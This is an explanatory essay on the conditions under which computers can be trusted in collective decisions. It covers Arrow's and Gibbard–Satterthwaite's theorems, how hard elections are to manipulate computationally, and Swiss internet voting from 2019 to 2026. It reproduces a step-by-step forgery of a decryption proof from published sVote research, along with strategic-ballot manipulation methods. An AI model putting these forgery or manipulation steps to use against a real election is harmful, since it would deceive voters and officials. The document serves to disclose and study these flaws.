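# Which computer science advances are needed before computers can be trusted in high-stakes collective decisions

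## What a computer must show before a group relies on it

A collective decision is a choice that binds or affects a whole group, made by combining the views or votes of its members or their representatives. Examples include an election, a residents' vote on part of a city's budget, and a three-person committee's choice of a chair. Machines have long played a part in such decisions. The ancient Athenians used a device called the kleroterion to pick council members at random, and in the 1960s scholars were already imagining electronic networks through which a whole nation could vote on its laws. *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper by an international group of researchers, sketches this history. Today computers count votes, draw lots for citizens' assemblies, divide budgets, judge electoral maps and summarise public opinion, and some governments are giving them more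 of this work. What must such a system show before a large group can rightly rely on it?

For most computing tasks, somebody can eventually tell whether the machine got it right, for example by checking whether a route planner's directions lead to the address. Dwork and Minow (2022) point out in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence* that programs which score people often lack this kind of "ground truth". When a program predicts whether a student will graduate within four years, there is not yet an outcome to compare the prediction with. That prediction can be checked later, but no later event reveals the right way to divide a budget that a group voted on, because the members wanted different things and the vote decided between their preferences.

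The losers also have to accept the result. Evidence that a program works well on average can satisfy an engineer's client, but a losing candidate's supporters want to know that it worked in their election, and they have every motive to doubt it. After the 2020 US presidential election, as Dwork and Minow recall, false claims about rigged voting machines spread even though the states had certified their results. Some participants also want to cheat. Unlike the weather, which doesn't change in response to a forecast, voters, candidates and foreign governments may study a voting system in order to manipulate it.

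### Six jobs, from counting to deciding

A computer can count, select people, combine preferences, propose options, advise or decide. In a vote count, the ballots determine one correct total, which a second count can confirm. When a computer selects people, such as by drawing a citizens' assembly by lot, the odds of selection must be right, but there is no single correct list of names. One draw reveals almost nothing about the odds because a fair lottery and a rigged one can produce the same list.

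When a computer combines people's preferences, its output is right or wrong only relative to some rule, and people can dispute the rule. Many cities that let residents vote on projects fund the most popular ones first until the money runs out. Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, objects that this can shut out minorities, since the rule ignores whether other projects a voter supported have already been funded. People can therefore have a legitimate complaint even when the computer applies the rule without error.

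Some systems work without an explicit rule for reaching a result. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes language models that draft statements for a group to endorse. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text and can act on instructions; its behaviour is learned and not written out as rules. Many drafts would be acceptable, and people can vote down a bad one, but they cannot vote for an option that was never listed. When a system advises officials, they remain answerable for the outcome, at least formally, but when it makes the decision itself, no person reviews its output before it takes effect. Boehmer mentions that courts and administrations already use algorithms in matters of bail amounts, sentence lengths and benefit claims.

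Further down this list, the computer does more of the judging and people have fewer ways to check it, so proof is more necessary but harder to get. The order is rough, since a miscounted national election does more damage than a program that decides on parking permits. But Boehmer raises the danger that officials will blame the system for bad decisions, and they have a much better excuse when the system decides than when it only counts.

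### Trust, and good reasons for it

People trust a system when they rely on it, but the system is trustworthy only if they have good reason to. Dwork and Minow take their account of trust from the political theorist Russell Hardin, who held that we trust someone because their interests include, to some extent, our own. A program has no interest in anyone's goodwill, so the grounds for relying on it have to come from the people who run it or from evidence that does not depend on them.

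Trust and trustworthiness can move in opposite directions. Boehmer cites research suggesting that adding a human to an automated procedure may make it seem more legitimate even when it makes the decisions worse. Dwork and Minow cite an experiment in which letting people give feedback to an algorithmic system lowered their trust in it, perhaps because they saw more of its mistakes. A survey that finds citizens content with a system is therefore weak evidence that they ought to be. That depends on whether the system meets five requirements.

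*Verifiability* means that people who do not trust a system's makers or operators can check that its result is right. A party observer who suspects the election office can recount a box of paper ballots and compare the totals. For votes cast online, cryptography has to provide this check. Boehmer notes that publishing the code helps experts but is of little use to the average citizen. A lack of verifiability also does harm when nobody cheats. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe reached more than 650,000 people online and produced 49 proposals. According to *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival*, it was so unclear how the contributions led to the proposals that politicians could easily disregard the outcome.

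*Value specification* means turning what a group wants, such as fairness or proportionality, into a precise rule that a computer can follow. Parents may all want school places to be given out fairly, but they still have to decide whether having a sibling at the school counts for more than living next door. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) gives the example that everybody agrees an online platform for public debate should include all its participants, but its programmers need to know what inclusion is and how far mathematics can capture it. Grossi expects more than one answer. Researchers often state such a rule as axioms, which are precise properties that a decision rule either satisfies for every input or does not.

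*Robustness to manipulation* is how well a system limits what anyone can gain by lying, colluding, faking identities or tampering. For example, if a club lets every email address vote for its president, one person can decide the election by opening enough accounts.

*Recoverability* is the ability to detect a failure in time and still reach a legitimate decision. If a town finds that its ballot scanner was faulty, it can recount the paper ballots within the week, but only if it kept them. With nothing but the scanner's total, it must repeat the election or accept a doubtful result. Dwork and Minow want spending on remedies to match the risk of error, and they say designers who call this too expensive are "scaling irresponsibly".

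*Comprehensibility* means that affected people without special training can understand how the result was reached and checked. At a village raffle, for example, everyone can watch a hand go into the hat. This requirement easily conflicts with the others. Boehmer's example is the method of equal shares, a newer rule for dividing a city budget that gives minorities their proportional share but that hardly anyone could carry out by hand. Boehmer would attach to each result an explanation simple enough to check on its own, rather than keep trying to explain the procedure. This is promising, but it assumes the group has already agreed what a good result looks like.

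### The majority cycle and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a computer is perfectly honest and anyone can check its work. It still cannot satisfy every reasonable wish about how to combine preferences, because some of those wishes contradict one another. The Marquis de Condorcet published the simplest case in 1785. Let a committee of three choose between a library, a park and a swimming pool:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
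|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | library | park | pool |
| Ben | park | pool | library |
| Chloe | pool | library | park |

The library beats the park by two votes to one (Ana and Chloe), the park beats the pool by two to one (Ana and Ben), and the pool beats the library by two to one (Ben and Chloe). The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whatever the committee picks, two of its three members would prefer something else. If the committee votes in rounds, with the winner of the first round facing the remaining option, the order determines the result. The pool wins if the first vote is between the library and the park, the library wins if it is between the park and the pool, and the park wins if it is between the pool and the library. In software, a single line of code that no voter sees may set that order.

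The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Earlier writers had examined voting methods one at a time. Arrow listed conditions and asked which methods could meet them. The setting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lays it out, is a finite group and a fixed set of alternatives. Each person ranks the alternatives, with ties allowed, and a procedure turns the list of individual rankings into one social preference. The conditions are these:

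- Unrestricted domain: the procedure accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking follows in every case.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks x against y depends, as far as people's preferences go, only on how each person ranks x against y.

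Arrow's theorem is that with more than two alternatives no procedure satisfies all five.

Majority voting meets every condition except social ordering, as the committee's example showed. The Borda count instead fails independence. With four options, it gives three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Suppose the committee adds a car park to its list and its members have new preferences. Ana and Ben both rank library, park, pool, car park, and Chloe ranks park, library, pool, car park. The library wins with eight points to the park's seven. If Chloe instead ranks park, pool, car park, library, the library drops to six points and the park wins with seven. The result between library and park has flipped, even though each member still ranks those two in the same order.

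More computing power does not help here, because the theorem covers every function from individual rankings to a social ranking, whether a person or an AI system computes it. The remaining options are to give up one of the conditions or to start from richer information than rankings. Simple majority works when there are only two alternatives. With more, preferences sometimes have a structure that helps. If a group is deciding how much to spend on the library, for example, each voter may have an ideal sum and like other sums less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with such "single-peaked" preferences and an odd number of voters, majority comparisons always yield a ranking, with the median voter's ideal at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves a group's preferences towards this structure.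 Relaxing the demand for a full ranking is a worse option. If strict preferences must be consistent but ties need not be, the remaining procedures give every member of some inner group a veto.

Independence is the hardest of the conditions to justify. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that in the US presidential election of 2000 it would have required the ranking of Gore against Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. It is hard to see why that information should be excluded. Iain McLean replies that a method without the condition suffers "gross manipulability", and Chloe's new ballot supports him, because if she lied about her preferences, the lie worked.

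### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose it was a lie, and Chloe really does rank the library second. By ranking it last, she gets the park, which she prefers. In their research survey *AI's War on Manipulation*, Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) show what can happen when many voters do this. In their invented election, 209 voters use the Borda count to choose among three options. L is ranked first and B second by 104 voters, 98 rank B first and L second, and 7 rank U first. If everyone votes honestly, B beats L by 307 points to 306. But if the supporters of L and B all move their rival to last place, U wins with 216 points, even though 202 of the 209 voters like it least.

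Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that changing the voting rule cannot generally prevent manipulation. Their theorem covers rules that ask each voter for a ranking and name a single winner without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win and no voter is a dictator (someone who always gets their favourite among the possible winners), the rule is manipulable, meaning that for some combination of true rankings, one voter can get a winner they like better by submitting a false ranking while everyone else's ballot stays the same. A rule of this kind can therefore be strategyproof, so that no participant can ever gain by misreporting, only if it has a dictator or at most two possible winners.

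Asking voters for grades instead of rankings offers a way around Arrow's theorem but not around Gibbard's voting theorem. Gibbard derived the voting result from a broader theorem about any procedure in which the participants' chosen actions, without any element of chance, determine the outcome. The broader theorem says that only trivial procedures guarantee every participant an action that is best whatever the others do.

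Single-peaked preferences help prevent strategic voting. Suppose everyone names their ideal sum for the library and the group adopts the median. A voter who wants less than the median can't change the result by naming an even smaller sum, and naming a larger one can only move the result further from their ideal.

Voting schemes that use chance can also be strategyproof. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives two examples: drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice, and drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them. He called both unattractive and proved that nothing much better exists. When voters submit rankings without ties, every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over schemes of two kinds: those in which only one voter affects the outcome, and those that restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of alternatives.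 Under the single-ballot lottery, an option that two per cent of voters rank first has a two per cent chance of winning, so cities and countries are unlikely to accept it for setting budgets or choosing presidents.

### Computational hardness as a defence

The theorem shows that an opportunity to manipulate exists somewhere, but not how often one arises or how a voter would find it. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) suggested that the difficulty of the search could protect an election. If a computer needed centuries to find a false ballot that helped the voter, it would hardly matter that one existed. They compared the idea to cryptography, where reading a message should be easy for the recipient and hard for everybody else.

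Their first result, however, was that for many common rules a manipulator who knows the other votes can find the false ballot with a short procedure. The manipulator puts their favourite at the top, then fills each following place with any candidate who can stand there without stopping the favourite from winning. If no candidate fits, no ballot would have worked. Chloe's ballot follows from this procedure if she insists on an outright win. The library would reach eight points and beat the park if she ranked it second, so she puts the pool there. It would tie with the park at seven points if she ranked it third, so she puts the car park there and the library last. The procedure works for the Borda count, plurality voting (one vote each, most votes wins) and several rules based on head-to-head contests.

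It fails for second-order Copeland, a rule that chess federations use to break ties. The rule scores each candidate by head-to-head victories minus defeats, and separates tied candidates by adding up the scores of the opponents each has beaten. Lifting a harmless candidate on the ballot may therefore raise the score of a rival who defeated that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody had found a method guaranteed to finish in reasonable time as the problem grows. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an election. Each undecided contest between two candidates stands for a statement that may be true or false, and the manipulator's favourite wins exactly when the outcomes satisfy every clause of the puzzle. Anyone who could always find the manipulation quickly could also solve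 every such puzzle quickly. John Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved a similar result for the single transferable vote, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places round by round.

NP-completeness, however, describes only the worst case, so some elections are hard to manipulate but the rest may be easy. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and conceded that good shortcuts would weaken their idea. They also noted that manipulation is hard only when there are many candidates. With five or ten candidates, a computer can try every possible ranking, since there are only 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten.

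Later theorems dealt with elections of every size. Friedgut, Kalai, Keller and Nisan (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, assumed that all rankings are equally likely and proved that a random false ballot from a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, treated rules with *q* ≥ 4 alternatives and *n* voters that favour no alternative by name. The share of ballot combinations open to manipulation is at least

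10⁻⁴ · ε² · *n*⁻³ · *q*⁻³⁰,

where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. They also found that a manipulator need not be clever: randomly reshuffling four neighbouring candidates on the ballot works often enough to be worth repeating. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition about favouring no alternative.

These results are easy to overstate. With ten voters and four candidates, the minimum share the formula guarantees is below one in 10²⁵, which is no practical threat. Mossel and Rácz say they did not try to find the best possible numbers. The theorems do show that opportunities for manipulation cannot become exponentially rarer as elections grow, which rules out the kind of protection a cryptographer would want. But they assume that voters rank candidates at random, which real voters don't do, so Faliszewski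 and Procaccia were right to call the matter unsettled in 2010. Their survey contains a more practical result about groups. Under rules such as the Borda count, a coalition much larger than the square root of the number of voters almost always succeeds with a simple plan, while a much smaller one almost never has a workable plan. A coalition's chances therefore depend far more on its size than on its computing power. Among 10,000 voters, the dividing line is on the order of a hundred people.

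Experiments support this. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to each cast one manipulative ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, under eight voting methods. The networks did not see the other ballots, only the kind of information a poll might reveal, such as which candidate would beat which head to head. This was enough for them to gain substantially by manipulating the Borda count. Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, yet the networks also gained by manipulating it in two of the three statistical models of voters.

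Some rules did resist manipulation. A manipulator with full information could gain a lot under instant runoff, a form of the single transferable vote, but the networks captured little of that gain. The most resistant methods overall were Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, and Split Cycle, which discards the weakest defeat in each majority cycle. A network told only who would win if everyone voted honestly could still get 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, but almost none under Minimax or Split Cycle. Resistance to manipulation therefore depends on both the rule and what voters can learn about each other before they vote. However, Holliday and colleagues tested only lone manipulators with small networks, and a rule that resisted those may still be vulnerable to a coalition or a stronger program.

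## Internet voting in Switzerland, 2019 to 2026

Most Swiss referendums ask voters to say yes or no to a proposal. With only two options, neither Arrow's theorem nor the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to simple majority voting, so the remaining problem is to count the votes correctly. Party observers can watch officials open and count paper ballots, but an online count gives them nothing to watch. Nor can anyone check the computer's records in the usual way, line by line like a bank statement, because the vote is secret and an election office cannot publish a list of who voted how.

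Switzerland has worked on internet voting for longer than most countries. Its citizens vote several times a year, and those who live abroad often depend on slow post. The cantons, which run the votes, have tried online voting on and off. Basel-Stadt offered it to citizens abroad from 2009 to 2019 and again from June 2023, according to its government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt. Federal rules require public scrutiny of the software, so outsiders have documented its faults in unusual detail.

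### From the voter's device to the count

In 2018, Swiss Post, the national postal company, proposed sVote 2.1, which the Spanish company Scytl had built. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, describes how the system works, and Swiss Post's current system follows the same outline.

Secrecy rests on ElGamal encryption. All calculations take place modulo a large prime number, so only the remainder after division by that prime matters. In sVote the prime had 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits. Everyone knows a base number *g*. The authorities hold a secret number *x* and publish *pk* = *g*ˣ. Getting from *x* to *g*ˣ is easy, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to get from *g*ˣ back to *x*, a task known as the discrete logarithm problem. To encrypt a message *m*, the voter's device picks a random number *r* and sends the pair

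(C₀, C₁) = (*g*ʳ, *m* · *pk*ʳ).

Anyone who knows *x* can raise C₀ to the power *x* to get *pk*ʳ, then divide C₁ by *pk*ʳ to recover *m*. Because *r* is random, two yes votes look different once encrypted.

A vote then goes through these steps:

1. Before the vote, a print office posts each voter a sheet with a secret return code for every possible answer.
2. The voter answers the questions on a phone or computer. Every possible answer has its own small prime number, and the device multiplies the chosen primes together and encrypts the product. If 5 stands for yes to the first question and 11 for no to the second, the ballot is 55. After decryption, factoring 55 gives back both answers.
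3. The device also raises each chosen prime to a secret power that is specific to the voter, encrypts the results and sends them along with the vote. Four servers, called control components, together apply a further secret power and decrypt. The outcome points to an entry in a table that holds the return code, and no server learns the answer itself.
4. The voter compares the codes on the screen with those on the sheet and, if they match, confirms the vote.
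5. When voting has closed, four mixing servers shuffle the encrypted votes one after another. Each changes their order and multiplies every vote by a fresh encryption of the number 1, which alters its appearance but not its content. A single honest server is enough to break the link between voters and votes.
6. Each mixing server holds a share of the secret key and removes its part of the encryption after shuffling. At the end the votes are readable, but nobody can tell whose they are.

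A dishonest server could replace votes during the shuffle or misreport them during decryption. Every step after the voter's choice therefore needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Auditors check these proofs. A mixing server, for example, has to prove that the votes leaving its shuffle are the ones that entered, without disclosing their new order.

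*Individual verifiability* means that each voter can check that the system recorded the vote they intended. The return codes make this possible. *Universal verifiability* means that others can check that the announced result follows from the recorded votes, using the proofs of shuffling and decryption. A system with both would have software independence, as polling stations do with paper ballots and audits, meaning that an undetected error in the software could not cause an undetectable error in the outcome.

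The Swiss definition of universal verifiability is weaker than the usual one. Cryptographers normally want the check to work even if every server is dishonest, but the Swiss ordinance assumes that at least one server-side component is honest. It also does not require a public board where anyone can see the encrypted votes. The print office must be honest too, because it knows every code. If it shared the codes with a hacked device, the device could send a different vote and still show the voter the expected codes.

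### The false proofs of 2019

Four cantons had used version 1.0 of sVote since 2016, and it was certified for up to half of their voters. Version 2.1 was meant to provide complete verifiability, and Swiss Post wanted approval to offer it to all voters. For the public review, Swiss Post released the specification and code under an agreement that required reviewers to wait at least 45 days before publishing any flaw. Haines and colleagues got the code from a copy circulating online. They read only a small fraction of it and found that a cheater could fake proofs at almost every step.

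The shuffle proof relied on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A server commits to certain numbers early in the proof and must not be able to change them later. To commit to a number *a*, it picks a random *r* and publishes Hʳ · Gᵃ, where H and G are fixed numbers. This is secure only if nobody knows which power of H equals G. Suppose a server knows that G = H⁵. It commits to *a* = 3 with *r* = 10, which gives H¹⁰ · H¹⁵ = H²⁵. Later it can claim that it committed to 1 with *r* = 20, since H²⁰ · H⁵ is also H²⁵. The exponent 5 is a *trapdoor*, a secret that lets the server claim it committed to any number it likes.

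In Scytl's code, each mixing server made these numbers itself by choosing a random exponent and raising *g* to it. The trapdoor was therefore in the server's memory, and auditors could not verify that the server had erased it. Haines and colleagues showed two ways a server could use the trapdoor to change votes and still produce a proof that would pass verification. The first server could replace votes if it also learned the random numbers that voters' devices had used to encrypt them. The last server could alter votes without those random numbers, but only for certain candidates and only if someone had rigged the election's parameters beforehand.

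The proof of correct decryption failed for a different reason. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *How not to prove your election outcome*, an earlier report under the same title, published the equations for a forgery. Suppose for simplicity that one server holds the whole key *x* and wants to prove that (C₀, C₁) decrypts to *m*. Write D for C₁/*m*. If *m* is correct, D equals C₀ˣ, so the server has to show that the same secret *x* leads from *g* to *pk* and from C₀ to D. An honest server does this as follows:

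- It picks a random *a* and computes B₀ = *g*ᵃ and B₁ = C₀ᵃ.
- It computes a challenge *c* = hash(*pk*, D, B₀, B₁). A hash function scrambles its inputs into a number that nobody can predict.
- It computes *z* = *a* + *cx* and hands over *c* and *z* as the proof.

The auditor recomputes B₀ as *g*ᶻ · *pk*⁻ᶜ and B₁ as C₀ᶻ · D⁻ᶜ, hashes them together with *pk* and D, and accepts if the result is *c*.

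The method is sound only if the server has to settle the whole statement before it learns the challenge. But C₀ is missing from the hash, so a cheat can choose it last:

- It picks random *a*, *s* and *t*, and sets B₀ = *g*ᵃ, D = *g*ˢ and B₁ = *g*ᵗ.
- It computes *c* = hash(*pk*, D, B₀, B₁) and *z* = *a* + *cx*, just as an honest server would.
- It computes *u* = (*t* + *sc*)/*z* and sets C₀ = *g*ᵘ.

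Now the auditor checks the proof:

*g*ᶻ · *pk*⁻ᶜ = *g*ᵃ⁺ᶜˣ · *g*⁻ᶜˣ = *g*ᵃ = B₀

C₀ᶻ · D⁻ᶜ = *g*ᵗ⁺ˢᶜ · *g*⁻ˢᶜ = *g*ᵗ = B₁

Both values come out right, so the hash gives *c* and the auditor accepts. But the statement is true only if D = C₀ˣ, meaning *sa* = *xt*. The cheat picked *a*, *s* and *t* at random from about 2²⁰⁴⁷ possibilities, so this equation almost never holds.

For example, let the prime be 23 and *g* = 2. The powers of *g* repeat after 11 steps, so exponents are taken modulo 11. Let *x* = 3, *a* = 4, *s* = 5 and *t* = 6, and suppose the hash gives *c* = 2. Then *z* = 10 and *u* = 16/10, which is 6 modulo 11 because 6 × 10 and 16 both leave remainder 5. Modulo 23, C₀ = 2⁶ = 18 and D = 2⁵ = 9. If the server declares that the vote is 4, it sets C₁ = 9 × 4 = 13. The true decryption is 13/18³, and 18³ is also 13, so the encrypted vote is 1 even though the server has a valid proof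 that it is 4.

In sVote, each mixing server shuffled the votes and then partly decrypted its own output, so it could arrange the shuffle to produce the C₀ it needed. It also needed the random numbers from the voters' devices. The forged vote would almost certainly have been nonsense, so the server could cancel votes for a chosen party but not transfer them to another. The official audit would have listed the cancelled votes in a file, confirmed that they were invalid, and passed the election. An alert official might have wondered how invalid votes had got that far, but Lewis and colleagues doubted that investigators could find the culprit without endangering the secrecy of some votes.

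The return codes were vulnerable too. Because of a similar omission from a hash, a hacked device could submit a nonsense vote and still obtain the codes the voter expected. Another weakness arose because the device only had to prove a fact about the product of the answers. Suppose a voter chooses yes on an important question and option A on a minor one. The hacked device encrypts no × A as the vote. For the return codes, it uses "yes" and "no × A ÷ yes", whose product is also no × A. All the proofs are then true, but the first code falsely confirms a yes. Haines and colleagues weren't sure this would have worked in practice, because the older version of the software withheld all the codes if one was invalid.

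Scytl's formal proof that the system was secure assumed that the shuffle was sound, and it covered a correct decryption proof that differed from the one in the code. A proof about the actual program would have had to address that difference. Haines and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate sabotage. They later heard that the software already contained a proper method for generating the commitment numbers but did not use it. As far as they knew, no official audit had noticed. Meanwhile, New South Wales in Australia was holding a state election with Scytl software that contained one of the flaws. The code used there was not open to the public, so the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed without the Swiss review.

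### The redesign and the public tests

Swiss authorities did not use any version of sVote in the referendum of May 2019 or the federal elections that October. The known flaws had clear remedies. A server has to hash the entire statement and derive the commitment numbers from a public text, such as the name of the election, using a method that anyone can repeat and that leaves no trapdoor. It was harder to establish how many unknown flaws remained. Swiss Post took over the software from Scytl, reworked it and opened the code to permanent public inspection. A new series of trials began in summer 2023.

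Inspection continued to reveal serious faults. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by the top-ranked security researcher in Swiss Post's reward programme, describes a flaw from 2022 that let a malicious USB stick run any program on a machine used in the vote. The researcher says that the system has improved a lot and that this attack no longer works.

In July 2026 Swiss Post again invited hackers to attack a copy of the system. According to Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026), nobody broke into the electronic ballot box, but the hackers submitted 85 reports, of which Swiss Post upheld six. It rated one high in severity, one medium and four low, and paid about 38,000 francs in rewards. The most severe flaw could have made the voting server unavailable but did not endanger any votes.

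These figures come from Swiss Post, whose staff decided which reports were valid. The claim that participation more than doubled is based on a count of internet addresses, 5,479 against 2,600 the year before, and one person can use several. The result is still some evidence of security, because anyone could read the code beforehand and the rewards for success were high. But it provides little evidence about the cantons' equipment, where the next failure occurred.

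### Three USB sticks in Basel

On Thursday, 5 March 2026, three days before a federal vote, officials in Basel-Stadt were preparing the count when they found that they might not be able to decrypt the electronic votes. They told the public on Friday. Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reported that about 1,800 people had voted online by then, 3.4 per cent of all votes received. More than 10,000 citizens abroad and 30 voters with disabilities were entitled to use the system. Marco Greiner, a spokesperson for the canton, told Swissinfo that staff had tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked, although colleagues had done the same thing successfully countless times. The canton could not read 2,048 electronic votes and did not count them, according to its official result, *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026).

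The lost votes could not have changed the outcome, because the national results were clear and Basel had no cantonal proposals on the ballot that day. But some voters learned of the problem too late to vote another way. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* describes how one of them, the former Basel politician Christine D'Souza, stood outside the city hall with a sign saying her vote didn't count. The cantonal government later upheld a complaint from a voter in Alsace and found that the failure had violated her political rights. She also sought a ruling from the Federal Court on whether officials had breached their duty of care, but the court declared her appeal inadmissible.

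Basel suspended its trial until the end of 2026 and ordered an external inquiry. The public prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry after police specialists found signs that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. The suspension was still in force on 30 November 2026, when Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reviewed the trials, and neither inquiry had a public outcome by then.

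The Reversemode article suggests sabotage. Secure USB sticks of the kind Swiss Post recommends commonly erase themselves after several wrong PINs, so someone with access to all three could have deliberately erased them. The article argues that three such sticks could not plausibly fail together by accident, and notes that opponents of online voting benefited. This is one outsider's inference from public documents, and part of it may be wrong. The article guesses that the sticks held the electoral board's passwords, but the cantons' own review says they held the administration board's. A shared fault in the sticks, or a mistake in preparing them, would also explain why all three failed.

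The canton insisted that Swiss Post's system was not at fault. The political scientist Michael Hermann replied that human error is part of the system too, and for the voters he is surely right, since they lost their votes either way. More of the usual scrutiny might not have helped, since examiners had assessed the infrastructure and procedures of Basel-Stadt and three other cantons two months earlier for the Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*. The failure did not let anyone falsify the result, and officials noticed it before the count. But Basel-Stadt lacked recoverability, because it had no second way to read the votes and no time to collect them again.

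### How many keys it should take

In autumn 2025, a few months before the Basel failure, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for cryptographers, elected its officers and directors online. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to read the result. One trustee permanently lost their part, so the association had to void the election and hold it again. For the repeat, it decided that any two of the three trustees would be enough.

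Changing the requirement from all three keys to any two makes failure much less likely if trustees lose their keys independently. If each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing their key, a scheme that needs all three fails when anyone loses a key, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. A scheme that needs any two fails only when at least two trustees lose their keys, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12 per cent.

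The price is weaker secrecy, since any two trustees can now join forces and decrypt individual votes before the shuffle. If each trustee is corrupt with a probability of 2 per cent, again independently, the same calculation applies in reverse:

| Keys needed | Nobody can read the result | Corrupt trustees can read individual votes |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 0.12% |
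| Any one | 0.0008% | 5.9% |

Two out of three is a sensible compromise on these numbers, but the numbers hold only if the sticks fail independently. If each of the three Basel sticks had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail together once in 125,000 votes, or about once in 31,000 years at four votes a year. The failures far more likely had a common cause, whether a manufacturing fault, a mistake in the procedure or a person with access to all three sticks.

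If there were a 1 per cent chance that a single event destroyed every key, the two-of-three scheme would fail 1.1 per cent of the time instead of 0.12 per cent. Adding more trustees with the same equipment would hardly help. It would help more to use devices from different makers, keep them in different buildings under different people, and decrypt a test vote with the real keys before voting opens. A paper copy in a sealed envelope would survive any electronic fault, but someone could steal it.

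### Can voting online ever be safe enough?

Many election-security researchers think that governments should not use online voting for public elections. Andrew Appel of Princeton University and other computer scientists argued in January 2026 that no known or foreseeable technology can make it secure. One reason is that a single malicious program can spread to 10,000 phones from anywhere in the world, whereas forging 10,000 paper ballots requires helpers and physical access.

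Return codes are meant to expose such a program, but they work only if voters compare them with the codes on their sheets. Suppose that one voter in five does so carefully and that a program alters 1,000 votes. About 200 people will see wrong codes, refuse to confirm and, if there is time, vote on paper. The other 800 altered votes will count. Officials would almost certainly notice such an attack, but they could not tell from 200 complaints how many other votes had changed, or whether some of the complainants had misread their sheets or were lying to discredit the result. They would also have no paper ballots to recount. A hacked device can also change the instructions on the screen, for instance by asking voters to type in the codes from their sheets and then telling them that everything is in order.

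Cryptography cannot prevent coercion when people vote at home. A domineering relative can watch someone vote on a phone, which a polling booth prevents, and a vote buyer can ask for the code sheet. The Swiss answer is that postal voting, which most Swiss voters already use, carries the same risk. That is a good answer in Switzerland, but it would be weaker in a country where people vote in booths.

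The Swiss authorities protect against hacking partly by restricting how many people can vote online. Federal rules set the limit at 30 per cent of a canton's electorate and 10 per cent of the national electorate, not counting citizens abroad. This limits the possible damage, but some Swiss referendums are very close. In 2015 a law on broadcasting fees passed by fewer than 4,000 votes, so 2,000 altered votes would have reversed the result. On 29 November 2026, 16,740 people voted online in St. Gallen alone, and 9,755 did so in Neuchâtel, which offered the option for the first time since 2019. The numbers will probably grow. Graubünden plans to extend online voting to 48 of its 100 municipalities in February 2027, and Geneva wants to resume its own trials with Swiss Post's system, as Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026) reports.

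The other safeguards are public testing and separate control components, which force an attacker to take over several servers. The history of sVote supports public testing, since outsiders found flaws that the official audits had missed. Separation is less convincing because Swiss Post runs the components and supplies their software, so an insider or a shared bug could affect several at once, much as one cause probably disabled all three sticks in Basel. The claim that at least one component is honest would be stronger if rival organisations ran them with independently written programs.

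After the Basel failure, the Federal Chancellery said that trials are meant to provide experience and that the incident underlined the need for them. That is reasonable as long as too few votes are at stake to change a result. For citizens abroad, the alternative may be a postal ballot that arrives too late. The critics' case is much stronger against a system for the whole electorate, where a single undetected flaw could change a national result and officials would have no second record to check.

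### Keeping votes secret for decades

A vote should stay secret long after the result is declared, for as long as the voter might suffer for it, which can be a lifetime. Swiss Post's system still uses ElGamal encryption, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break by solving the discrete logarithm problem with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. The computer's owner could calculate the secret key *x* from the public key and read every vote encrypted with that public key. Shuffling would not protect voters, because the owner could decrypt the votes as they were before the shuffle, when each was still linked to a voter's card.

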